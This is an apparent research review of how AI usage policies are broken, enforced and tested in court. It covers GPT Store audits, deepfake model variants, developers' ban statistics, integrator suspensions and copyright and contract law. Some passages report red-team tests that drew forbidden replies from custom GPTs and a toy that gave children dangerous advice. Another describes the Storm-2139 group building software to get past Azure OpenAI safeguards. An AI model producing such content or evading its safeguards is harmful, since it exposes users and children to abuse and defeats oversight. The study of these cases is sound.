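Shen, Shen and colleagues made a much larger count in *GPTracker*. Every two weeks from March to October 2024, they searched the store for each of the 10,000 most common English words, collecting 755,297 GPTs in total. They used a language model to score each GPT's name, description and suggested opening questions for signs of prohibited uses such as fraud, malware and illegal activity, and flagged those that scored above a cut-off. In a hand-labelled test sample, 74% of the flagged GPTs were real violations, and the system caught 83% of all violations. Two of the researchers then reviewed the 3,166 GPTs flagged in the full collection. They agreed that 2,051 were violations, or about 0.27% of all the GPTs collected.

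The true share was probably higher, because the method could detect only builders who stated a forbidden purpose on a public page. A separate scan found 446 GPTs with links to domains that security tools had flagged for phishing, malware or spam, and their builders tended to present these GPTs as legitimate services. Shen and colleagues also left out some rules, including the ban on romantic companions and the restrictions on legal, financial and health advice.

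Most of the 1,634 builders behind the 2,051 GPTs don't look like determined rule-breakers, since 92% made only one. But one builder published 97 in four hours, all meant to get AI-written text past detection software. Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 GPTs to OpenAI in September 2024, and 1,316 were gone two weeks later. Over the whole study, they found only five builders who replaced a removed GPT with a similar one. Some builders may have come back under new accounts, and the study ended about a month after the mass removal. Still, the written ban alone had not stopped these builders, and removal seems to have stopped most of them for at least a few weeks.

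### Violations that builders may not have planned

Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested how GPTs responded to requests for forbidden help. They searched the store with 15 keywords, such as "girlfriend", "hacker" and "homework", and successfully tested 782 GPTs. OpenAI's GPT-4o model wrote direct requests to suit each GPT's description, and the researchers sent five of them to each GPT. GPT-4o also judged the replies. A GPT counted as violating the policy if any of its replies was forbidden.

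By this standard, 58.7% of the GPTs violated it, including 98.0% of the romance group, about two-thirds of the academic group and 7.4% of the cybersecurity group.

GPT-4o, which judged the replies, agreed with a human reviewer on 97.5% of a test set of 40. But one flagged reply was enough for a GPT to fail, so small judging errors add up. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 2.5% of acceptable replies, a GPT that gave five acceptable replies would still have about a 12% chance of failing (1 − 0.975⁵). The real rate of wrong flags must have been lower in the cybersecurity group, where only 7.4% of GPTs failed, though some of those failures could be mistakes. Errors of this size can't explain the results for romance or academic work.

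A bigger problem with the romance figure is that the test was broader than the rule. OpenAI had banned GPTs *dedicated* to romantic companionship, but Rodriguez and colleagues counted any GPT that engaged in romantic role-play when asked. One of their search keywords was "relationship", which probably also returned relationship coaches. A coach that agreed to role-play once would count as a violation, even if its builder had only wanted to help couples argue less. Many of the GPTs in this group did adopt the persona of a romantic partner, and some advertised similar chatbots elsewhere, so deliberate violations were clearly common, but 98% is probably an overestimate.

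The researchers also sent the same requests to GPT-4 without any customisation. Of the 688 sets of requests they could repeat, 93% led to the same verdict. In 34 cases the customised GPT had failed and plain GPT-4 passed, while in 14 the reverse happened. Most of the violations therefore came from behaviour the model already had.

This makes it easy for a careless integrator to break a rule. Suppose the algebra-tutoring company publishes its tutor as a GPT, and its instructions don't mention graded work. A pupil pastes in a take-home exam, and the tutor answers every question. As the researchers read the ban on academic dishonesty, the tutor has broken it, although nobody at the company decided to help pupils cheat. In the study, a popular GPT advertised for searching and summarising documents similarly wrote a complete university essay on request. To avoid such breaches, a builder has to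 know the rule, expect the request and instruct the model to refuse.

Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2025), in *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, found another kind of violation that may often be careless. In May 2024 they collected 119,274 GPTs, mostly through unofficial directories, and the 4,592 "Actions" that connected some of them to outside services. OpenAI prohibited Actions from collecting passwords and other security credentials, but 9.1% of the GPTs with Actions had at least one that did.

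Only 4.6% of GPTs had any Actions, so those that collected credentials made up about 0.4% of the whole sample, or roughly 500 GPTs. Most of them asked for API keys, which are codes that let one program use another's service. About 40 asked for passwords. One task-management assistant collected users' names and passwords for an outside service. Wu and colleagues used a language model to sort the descriptions of what each Action collected by data type, and about 92% of its labels were correct. Since credentials are a rare category, even a few mistakes could change these counts noticeably.

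Many of these builders probably wanted to offer an ordinary feature, such as signing in to a calendar or a database for the user, but built it in a way that OpenAI had banned. A clear error message when a builder added a password field might have prevented many of these violations.

OpenAI could also have afforded to look for the other violations. Rodriguez and colleagues spent $10.06 in model fees to test 782 GPTs, or about 1.3 cents each. At that price, testing all three million GPTs that users had created by early 2024 would cost about $39,000. When the researchers emailed OpenAI their evidence, it asked them to report each GPT through a public form. Two weeks later, seven of the reported GPTs were gone.

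### Other stores and later rules

None of these audits shows how many forbidden GPTs people would have built without a ban. Comparing stores with different rules might help. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, collected 786,036 apps from six stores and found that 15,996 (2.0%) generated harmful content. Two of the stores, Coze and Cici, had terms of service but no usage guidelines for app builders. However, the researchers found Character.AI apps by searching for words from a dictionary of toxic terms, while most of the GPTs came from an existing general dataset. A difference in violation rates between Character.AI apps and GPTs could therefore reflect how the researchers found them.

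OpenAI has changed its rules since most of this research was done. Fortune (2025) reported in October that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, planned to let ChatGPT write erotica for verified adults. On 29 October 2025, OpenAI replaced its separate rules for each service with one set for all its products. The romance ban was specific to GPTs, so the 98% violation rate applies only to the old policy. Academic dishonesty is still prohibited.

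The store is also closing. *Το ChatGPT τελειώνει ένα από τα καλύτερα χαρακτηριστικά* (Koumpouras, 2026) reports that OpenAI will retire custom GPTs on 11 December 2026. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* encourages builders to move to plugins, which combine reusable instructions with connected apps. Plugin builders will have many of the same reasons to break the rules, but the GPT audits can't show how many will do so.

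### Forbidden uses of downloadable models

Image models are the clearest example of how people use downloaded models despite a ban. People adapt them by training small add-on files, often called variants, some of which enable a model to depict a particular person.

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford analysed the public descriptions of model variants on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models. They found almost 35,000 variants made to depict identifiable people, mostly on Civitai. People had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of these variants, 96% depicted women. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

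Many of the variants were for Stable Diffusion, whose early licences prohibited using the model to harass or defame people. Civitai also banned sexual images of real people, yet many uploaders used labels that signalled this purpose. Some of them must have known they were breaking the rules, or at least inviting others to. The download count doesn't show how many forbidden images people made, because someone may download hundreds of variants and use few of them, or make thousands of images with just one.

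In May 2025 Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, banned all variants depicting real people. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had put more than 5,000 of the removed variants on Hugging Face. That is far fewer than Civitai had hosted, so the stricter rule probably made variants harder to find, though it couldn't affect copies people had already downloaded.

Meta's ban on military uses of Llama also failed to stop researchers linked to the Chinese army. In November 2024, Pomfret and Pang reported for Reuters (*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*) that Chinese researchers had adapted an early Llama model into a tool called ChatBIT. Some of them worked at institutions under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. In a June 2024 paper, the researchers described ChatBIT as a tool for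 military dialogue and question answering, and envisaged uses in intelligence work and operational decisions.

Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its acceptable-use policy. It could do little else, because it couldn't delete the researchers' copy and a lawsuit against a foreign military institute was unlikely to succeed. Days later, Meta opened Llama to US defence users.

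The ChatBIT paper is good evidence that the ban didn't prevent military research. It is weaker evidence about deployment. The researchers described a model they had built and tested, but Reuters did not establish that any army unit was using it. The case is also unusual because it is public. A military laboratory that wanted to hide its use of Llama could have left the model's name out of its paper or published nothing.

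In both cases, the developer could hardly punish the people involved. Most Civitai users are anonymous individuals, and American courts have no practical power over the Chinese army. A company with customers, assets and a legal department in the same country as the developer has much more to lose.

### Companies that avoid legal risk

Klyman expects such companies to comply even with the licences of open-weight models. A bank, for example, could lose far more from a lawsuit or bad publicity than it would gain from a forbidden use of Llama. Klyman expects the licences to affect individuals much less, although most individuals do not want to generate prohibited content.

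However, a company can obey a prohibition and still pursue the forbidden use by switching to another model. Klyman notes that cautious lawyers may recommend a model without such restrictions. For example, a defence contractor that wants a model to summarise surveillance reports might find that Llama's licence bans military use. It could build the same tool with Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B, which is released under Apache 2.0, without breaching Meta's terms.

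The ability to switch also puts pressure on developers. Klyman suggests that developers who want as many business customers as possible may leave out use restrictions so that lawyers have nothing to object to. If so, the caution that makes companies obey prohibitions also discourages developers from writing them.

There is some evidence that lawyers pay attention to these policies. After OpenAI's October 2025 changes, the American law firm Baker Donelson published *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a guide for organisations that deploy AI. The guide compares the revised policies of OpenAI and Anthropic with state laws on AI therapy, such as one in Illinois that bars AI from providing therapy unless a licensed professional delivers the service. Clients who read it will at least know that the policies exist.

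But the guidance doesn't show that any client changed a product. If a clinic in Illinois stopped using an AI therapist, it would probably do so because of the law. The policy would matter more in a state without such a law.

Prominent organisations often leave licence texts out of their Hugging Face uploads, which gives some reason to doubt that large companies are careful in general. But such an omission rarely leads to trouble, and a company's lawyers might check a product much more closely if it could lose the company its access to Claude or ChatGPT.

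The low rate of openly forbidden GPTs can't settle the question either, because most builders presumably never wanted to make anything forbidden.

Klyman's argument that companies comply therefore rests mainly on reasoning about incentives. A survey could test it by asking companies which AI products they had dropped or redesigned in the past year because of a developer's terms, and whether they had then built the same product on another model. Purchasing records would be better evidence, because they might include a lawyer's note, written at the time, explaining why the company rejected a model.

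## How often do developers act against violators?

Removals from the GPT Store seem to have deterred builders whom the written rules had not. An integrator deciding how seriously to take a rule would therefore want to know how often developers enforce it. That depends on how many people break the rule and how many of them the developer catches. Developers publish some figures on the accounts they act against but almost nothing on the violations they miss.

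### What developers disclose about enforcement

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (May 2024) provides a baseline. Its researchers contacted 19 developers, and 14 reported on their own practices. Ten of the 14 gave some detail about how they enforced their usage policies, and eight said whether users could appeal. Google reported that it had taken no action under its generative AI policy. According to Wan and colleagues, several companies used these reports to clarify how they enforced their rules, so the baseline partly reflects how hard the researchers pressed them.

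For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on five questions about acceptable-use policies. The average was 69%, among the highest for any topic in the index. All 13 companies earned both points for stating who may use the model and for what, but together they earned 19 of the 39 points available for describing how they enforce their policies, publishing enforcement statistics, and explaining how the rules vary between regions. Only Anthropic earned all three of these points. AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM and Writer earned two each, six companies including OpenAI and xAI earned one each, and Meta earned none.

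Wan and colleagues no longer score appeals, so the index doesn't show whether the figure of eight in 14 has improved. They ask for enforcement statistics instead, which is probably a better test because a company can describe an elaborate process it rarely uses.

OpenAI's disclosures in the index became less detailed. In 2024 it relied on the GPT-4 system card, where it described human reviewers, automated detection, warnings, suspensions and bans. In the card for its later o3 model, it disclosed little beyond the model's ability to refuse to generate an image if a request may violate the company's policies.

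The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had explained its process in a report required by the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA). The law makes online companies report on how they moderate content. OpenAI's report for 2024 described an automated system that tracks each account's violations and sends warnings. Users who repeatedly misuse the services can lose access to one of them or their whole account. Human reviewers usually confirm violations that could lead to termination, and they also review appeals. OpenAI therefore appears to have the data to show how many users offend again after a warning, which would be one of the most useful figures it could publish.

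Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) also found uneven disclosure. It reviewed 13 providers and rated progress on reporting incidents and policy violations as moderate among the leading providers and limited among the rest.

### Anthropic's 11.4 million banned accounts

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned, appeals it has received and bans it has overturned on its *System Trust and Reporting* page (2026). Older versions of the page (Anthropic, February 2025; Anthropic, August 2025) cover the year to June 2025. The campaign No AI Lockout, which criticises how AI companies handle appeals, reproduces Anthropic's figures for the following six months.

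| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as share of appeals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and Anthropic gives no reason on the page. Claude may have gained many users, Anthropic may have become better at detecting violations, or people may have created more fake accounts.

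Anthropic may also have changed what it counts. In August 2025 it introduced the figures by saying it could ban users who violated its usage policy. By July 2026 the same passage also mentioned its consumer terms, its commercial terms and its policy on supported regions. Anthropic's help page *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban. Someone banned for that reason may never have asked Claude for anything harmful. The 11.4 million bans therefore can't all be counted as misuse, and Anthropic doesn't say how many were.

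The share of appeals that succeeded also roughly tripled. This could mean that Anthropic banned more people by mistake, or that it reviewed appeals more generously. If the 10.6% success rate applied to all 11.4 million bans, about 1.2 million would have been mistakes. The real number is probably much lower, because people who have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. But people appealed only 3.5% of the bans, and some people with a good case surely didn't appeal.

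Counting accounts also doesn't show how many people each ban affects. Suppose Anthropic bans 1,000 accounts opened by one spammer and, in the same week, the algebra-tutoring company's single account, which serves 50,000 pupils. The spammer adds 1,000 to the total and the tutoring company adds one, although the company's ban affects far more people. Anthropic doesn't separate integrators from individuals, so outsiders can't tell whether the total includes ten integrators or 10,000.

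The page doesn't give the detection rate either. If 12 million accounts had broken the rules, 11.4 million correct bans would mean that Anthropic caught 95% of them. If 100 million had, it would have caught about 11%. The published total fits both cases, though an integrator considering breaking a rule would see very different risks in them. The page also omits the number of warnings and temporary limits, and the number of people who returned with a new account.

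According to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic looks for violations by running versions of Claude as classifiers, each checking conversations in real time for a particular kind of violation. It also takes reports from users. The report covers only parts of the consumer service Claude.ai from May to December 2025, so it contains nothing on companies that build products through the API.

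### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI's main page for such figures, *Trust & transparency*, gives no comparable total. For the first half of 2026, it lists government requests for user data and 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse. Anthropic sent the same centre 15,079 reports in that period. OpenAI has many more users, and the two companies may detect different shares of the material, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's users behave worse.

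Both companies count these reports carefully, probably largely because US law requires them to report such material when they find it. Partnership on AI concluded that the prevalence of other kinds of misuse remains unknown.

OpenAI also publishes enforcement data for the EU. According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the figures cover EU users of ChatGPT, its search function, GPTs, the Sora 1 video generator and a forum for developers. The list does not include the API, so a company that builds an app on OpenAI's models would not appear in the figures. A user who only received a warning can count as suspended, because OpenAI records warnings under "suspension". OpenAI may also count several actions against one piece of content.

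OpenAI's misuse reports are more informative about individual cases. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month. A network is a group of accounts working together, so this number isn't comparable with Anthropic's.

The 2026 reports describe more of these groups. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers a romance scam that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. The scammers typed some prompts into ChatGPT by hand and also ran an automated chatbot to talk to their targets. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group that used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to promote an influencer's criticism of the United States. The group also used ChatGPT to polish its work reports, which let OpenAI see how it operated.

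These reports are good evidence that OpenAI bans some serious offenders, and they sometimes include unflattering details. For example, in the October 2025 report, OpenAI described a propaganda operation, probably from Russia, that had returned after earlier enforcement. But OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and doesn't say how many banned groups return. Some groups also use several companies' models, so a ban from one company may only slow them down.

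Since January 2025, Google's threat analysts have published similar reports on how government-backed hackers used its Gemini models. Google reported no action in 2024, and although the newer reports describe it disabling accounts, they focus on the hackers' techniques rather than how often Google acts. Microsoft mostly discloses individual operations. In February 2024, for example, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had shut out five hacking groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

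### Integrators that lost access

Almost all of these figures and cases concern individuals or criminal groups. Public cases against integrators are rare enough to describe one by one.

In January 2024 a political group supporting Dean Phillips, a Democrat running for US president, launched Dean.Bot, a chatbot that answered voters' questions in his persona. Delphi, a start-up, had built it on OpenAI's technology. OpenAI prohibited political campaigning and had publicly repeated the rule that same week. After The Washington Post reported on the bot, OpenAI suspended Delphi's account within days, and Delphi took the bot down shortly before the New Hampshire primary. According to the Post, the political group had by then asked Delphi to switch the bot to an open-source model, so it might have kept running despite the suspension.

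A year later, an engineer posted videos of a motorised rifle that aimed and fired on spoken commands, which OpenAI's API interpreted. OpenAI cut off the engineer's access under its weapons rules. It told Futurism that it had found the violation itself and had contacted the engineer before any reporter asked. But the videos had already spread widely online, so OpenAI may have learned of the violation from them.

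OpenAI suspended the toy maker FoloToy's access to its models after the consumer organisation PIRG tested Kumma, FoloToy's talking teddy bear, which ran on GPT-4o. In long conversations with testers, the bear explained where to find knives and how to light matches, and discussed sexual fetishes in detail. PIRG published the results on 13 November 2025, and OpenAI confirmed the suspension within about a day. FoloToy took its toys off sale and announced a safety review.

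The bear was back on sale before the end of the month. FoloToy said it had spent a week reviewing and strengthening its safeguards, and Futurism reported that customers could again choose OpenAI models, this time from the newer GPT-5.1 family. It is unclear what OpenAI required before restoring access. Of these cases, this one comes closest to showing enforcement improving a product instead of ending it. But FoloToy also faced bad publicity just before Christmas, and might have withdrawn and fixed the bear even without the suspension.

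PIRG found similar problems in December 2025 with a toy rabbit that another company, Alilo, advertised as using an OpenAI model. OpenAI told Ars Technica that it had no direct relationship with Alilo, had seen no API traffic from the company's domain, and was investigating. An integrator can buy access through a reseller or lie about which model it uses, and either would make it hard for OpenAI to find an account to suspend.

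The largest customer to lose services was Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the unit had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud, using a system that had been running since 2022. Microsoft ordered an outside review on 15 August. On 25 September it announced that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services because the company did not allow mass surveillance of civilians.

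Microsoft had completed an earlier review of its work with the Israeli military in May and found no evidence of a breach of its terms. It explained that it does not look at customers' stored content, and acknowledged that the Guardian's reporting had drawn on outside sources that Microsoft could not use. The action was also limited, and the military kept its other Microsoft services. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's cloud soon after the August story. Much of the case concerned storage rather than AI models, but it shows how little a host may know about a large customer's use of its services.

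### Who finds the breaches

Reporters prompted two of these four suspensions (Dean.Bot and the Israeli unit), and a consumer group prompted a third (the bear). OpenAI says it acted on its own in the fourth. These cases suggest that developers often miss breaches by integrators, but they don't show that outsiders find most of them. When a developer catches an integrator through its own monitoring, neither has much reason to announce it, whereas reporters nearly always publish what they find. Developers could therefore be suspending hundreds of integrators without the public knowing.

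Developers' own systems almost certainly find most violations by individual users, since nobody outside Anthropic could have reported 11.4 million accounts. But outside leads matter in some of the more serious cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes banning a group in Cambodia that ran investment, romance and gambling scams. OpenAI began its investigation after a lead from WhatsApp.

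Much of the difference probably comes from what the developer can see. A request for malware looks suspicious on its own, but a child asking a teddy bear about matches may look to OpenAI like an adult asking the same question, unless the instructions sent with the request reveal that the product is a toy. Similarly, if the algebra-tutoring company marks graduation exams without a human check, its requests may be identical to those for marking homework. Someone at the school would notice the breach much sooner than a classifier would.

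Outsiders therefore need a reporting channel that works, and the evidence that they have one is mixed. OpenAI removed most of the GPTs that Shen and colleagues reported, but few of those that Rodriguez and colleagues reported. In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old in Ireland and used OpenAI's form to report 20 harmful answers from ChatGPT. The group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes one reply in two weeks, which didn't identify the report it was answering. These reports were about ChatGPT's own behaviour, not an integrator's, and OpenAI may have acted on some without replying. Still, a parent who used the same form to report a toy would have had little reason to expect an answer.

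### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

Developers can also sue violators, as Microsoft did with a group it calls Storm-2139. Members collected API keys that Microsoft's customers had accidentally exposed online and used them to enter the customers' Azure OpenAI accounts. They built software to bypass the service's safeguards, then sold access, along with instructions for making forbidden content. Buyers used it to produce sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

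Microsoft discovered the stolen keys in July 2024 and sued in a federal court in Virginia that December, at first without knowing the defendants' names. The court let Microsoft seize a website that was central to the operation. Members of the group then began blaming each other in online chats, and some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but was withholding their names because of possible criminal investigations.

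Microsoft's own monitoring led to this case, and the company went much further than banning accounts. But besides violating a usage policy, the members of Storm-2139 stole keys from integrators and used the service those customers had paid for. Microsoft's claims included computer fraud. The suit is therefore little evidence of whether Microsoft would sue a paying customer who broke a rule on acceptable content.

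### Action against copying

Developers also forbid customers from using a model's answers to build a competing model. Klyman observes that developers use their policies to exclude competitors as well as to prevent harm. The usual concern is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on many of another model's answers and so gains some of that model's abilities cheaply.

In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. That August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Wired reported that Anthropic objected to OpenAI's technical staff using its coding tools before GPT-5 launched. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was normal practice, and Anthropic said it would keep allowing access for safety tests and performance comparisons.

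Anthropic gave much more detail in February 2026, when it accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It traced more than 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, estimated each company's share, and described which of Claude's abilities each had tried to copy. Google reported the same month that someone had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts designed to reveal its reasoning.

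The 24,000 accounts would make up only 0.2% of Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026, so these three campaigns explain almost none of the increase. But they show that Anthropic can link thousands of accounts to a single company when it looks closely. It has published nothing as detailed about, for example, children's apps that lack the safeguards it asks for.

### Are business terms enforced harder?

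This contrast may mean that developers care more about rules that protect their business than about rules that protect the public. They have an incentive to, because a developer bears the loss when a competitor copies its model, but a family does when a toy gives a child dangerous advice.

Distillation is also easier to detect, however, because thousands of accounts sending similar prompts around the clock leave a pattern in the developer's records that a single toy maker doesn't. Developers also put considerable effort into enforcing some rules that protect the public. Anthropic compares images that users upload to its own services with databases of known child abuse material, and these matches led to 12,614 of its reports in the first half of 2026. It has a strong legal reason to do this, but it built other classifiers to enforce its own policy.

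It would be fairer to compare what developers do once they have good evidence of a breach. OpenAI was not lenient when it suspended both Delphi and FoloToy within days, but reporters were following both cases, and it reinstated FoloToy within weeks. Anthropic was not especially harsh with OpenAI, its largest competitor, which kept some access despite the alleged breach. With so few cases, there is no clear sign that developers punish one kind of breach more severely than the other.

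The difference seems to come from how hard developers look for each kind of violation. They have investigated copying on their own initiative and traced it to named companies, but other people uncovered most of the known breaches by integrators that endangered the public. This conclusion is tentative because developers may keep their other investigations private. Anthropic could test it by breaking down its 11.4 million bans by the rule broken and reporting how many of the accounts belonged to businesses.

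## Do the terms hold up in court?

A developer can suspend an account without going to court. If it wants compensation, or wants to stop someone running a downloaded copy of its model, it may have to sue, and a court will then decide whether its terms are binding. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Princeton computer scientist Henderson and Stanford law professor Lemley doubt that many of these terms are binding under American law. When they wrote, they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its rules on responsible use, even where people were plainly breaking them.

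### Does anyone own a model's weights?

Henderson and Lemley start with copyright because it gives an owner rights against everybody, whereas a contract binds only the people who made it. A licence is permission to copy a work on certain conditions. Someone who copies the work and ignores the conditions may be infringing copyright, even if they got their copy from a stranger and never agreed to the licence.

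Developers probably have no copyright in what their models write. The US Copyright Office registers only works with a human author. It compares a typical prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist, with the machine deciding how to carry them out. In March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the human-author requirement in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture that a computer supposedly made alone. In their terms, many developers also give up any claim to the outputs.

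The weights raise a similar problem. They are billions of numbers set by a training program. Developers choose the data and the training method, but not the individual numbers. US copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and the weights are arguably just a procedure for turning an input into an output. Copyright does protect compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers that people can't read. Henderson and Lemley distinguish the two on the grounds that a programmer wrote the software's source code, whereas nobody wrote the weights.

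They reject two other copyright arguments for enforcing the terms. A developer could claim copyright in the model as a collection of its training data, but it usually doesn't own that data, and arguing that the model contains copies would help the writers who are suing the developer. The software that runs the model is probably copyrighted, but users can run the weights with different software.

The argument about outputs is stronger than the one about weights, on which no court appears to have ruled. However, Jewitt and colleagues, in their audit of permissive licences, regard the law on distributing models inside applications as fairly settled, because courts have enforced open-source licence conditions through copyright. But those cases concerned code that people had written, so they don't settle whether weights qualify for copyright. In 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites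 hosting unofficial copies of its first Llama model, which could have led to a test of the question. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices.

Even if weights are copyrighted, a developer might not be able to enforce every rule through copyright. Courts treat some licence terms as conditions on the permission to copy and others as ordinary promises, and only breaching a condition infringes copyright. A ban on sending spam restricts what someone does with a model after copying it, so a court might treat it as an ordinary promise. The developer would then need a contract to enforce it.

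### What a contract can do

Courts generally enforce online terms when a user has to click "I agree", and usually don't when the terms are only posted on the site. Sign-up pages that say "by continuing, you accept our terms" fall in between. Kim, in *AI and the Fine Print Disruption of Copyright*, notes that properly presented terms can bind consumers who regularly fail to read them. An integrator therefore can't avoid being bound by a usage policy by showing that nobody at the company opened it.

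A harder problem is preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Contract law is state law, and the Copyright Act overrides state claims that amount to copyright under another name. To survive, a claim needs an extra element that makes it different in kind from a complaint about copying. Appeals courts disagree about whether a contract supplies one:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a simple two-party contract is different from copyright because it binds only those who agree to it. Courts that follow this decision rarely find a contract claim preempted.
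- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit rejected a claim by a website that transcribed song lyrics it didn't own. The site said Google had broken its terms by copying the transcriptions. The court found that this was really an attempt to control copying.

A federal trial judge in California went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). X had tried to use its terms to stop a company from collecting and selling public posts, which belong to X's users. The judge wrote that enforcing the terms this way would create X's "own private copyright system" and conflict with the one Congress designed. The decision does not bind other courts, but Henderson and Lemley think its reasoning could decide many AI cases if other judges adopt it.

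Bans on distillation, which is using a model's outputs to train a competitor, would probably do worst under this reasoning, because the developer is trying to control the copying of text it doesn't own. They may also conflict with antitrust law and state rules against non-compete agreements. Rules on responsible use have a better chance. A ban on impersonating real people, for example, protects privacy and has little to do with copying. Henderson and Lemley expect narrow, specific rules of this kind to survive most often. Yet developers' most visible investigations have been into distillation.

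A developer that wins may still recover very little, because it has to show its losses from the breach. Other laws offer limited help. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who have lawful access to a computer system don't break the federal anti-hacking law merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose. The Copyright Office has said that bypassing a model's safeguards doesn't count as breaking a digital lock under copyright law. Microsoft's case against Storm-2139 was stronger because the group had used stolen keys to get in.

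### Two integrators who break a rule

Suppose the algebra-tutoring company marks graduation exams with Claude and no teacher checks the results. The company agreed to Anthropic's terms when it opened its account. The rule it broke requires human review and doesn't concern copying, so copyright law is unlikely to preempt Anthropic's claim. But Anthropic would struggle to show any financial loss, since the company paid for every exam it marked and the harm fell on the pupils who got wrong marks. Anthropic might recover almost nothing by suing, and closing the account would be much simpler.

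Suppose the start-up whose app sends bulk sales emails with a relabelled copy of Gemma 2 had downloaded the model after a second programmer had also modified it. If copyright covers the weights, Google may have a claim against the start-up even though the model passed through two other people first. If it doesn't, Google needs a contract, and the start-up never made one with Google. Google could sue the first programmer for dropping its terms, but it couldn't cut off access to the model by closing an account.

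The start-up still faces legal risk because it can't know how a court would rule on the weights. A cautious lawyer might tell it to use a model with a clearer history.

### Replies to the "mirage" argument

Henderson and Lemley concede that contract claims may succeed against people who actually agreed to the terms, especially in courts that follow *ProCD*. They also accept that a company renting out a model can enforce its rules by cutting off access. An integrator with an account could therefore lose access for breaking the terms, even if a court wouldn't enforce them.

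In a San Francisco case in April 2026, a woman asked a court to keep her former boyfriend off ChatGPT because she feared he would use it to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued, and that the judge ordered it to stay blocked. OpenAI said it had acted when it first learned of the situation, while the woman's lawyer said it had refused to act for months. OpenAI could suspend the man without suing him for breaking its terms, but only the court order prevented it from restoring his account.

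Uncertainty about whether a clause is enforceable can also deter a company from breaking it, because winning a lawsuit may cost more than complying. Henderson and Lemley have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms. Henderson and Lemley also cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel they should keep contracts even when a court wouldn't enforce them.

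These terms probably deter careful people most. Llama 3.2's policy, for example, forbids deliberately removing the model's safety measures and makes no exception for good-faith research. A university researcher might abandon a safety test because of that clause, while a scammer would ignore it. Developers also have reasons not to sue. Many train on data scraped from websites whose terms forbid it, so a ruling that such terms are binding could be used against them, and a ruling that they aren't would weaken the developers' own policies. This makes the threat of a lawsuit less credible, at least to people who have followed legal developments closely.

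### Terms of use as a defence

A developer can also rely on its terms when somebody sues it. In that case, it doesn't have to find the violator or prove that it lost money.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. According to TechSpot, the company argued that his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused or contributed to the harm. OpenAI cited several parts of its terms:

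- Users must follow its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*.
- Users must not bypass safety measures, which OpenAI said Raine had done (Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide*).
- Users agree not to rely on the output as their sole source of truth.

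Besides citing its terms, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming a teenager for conversations it had programmed ChatGPT to allow.

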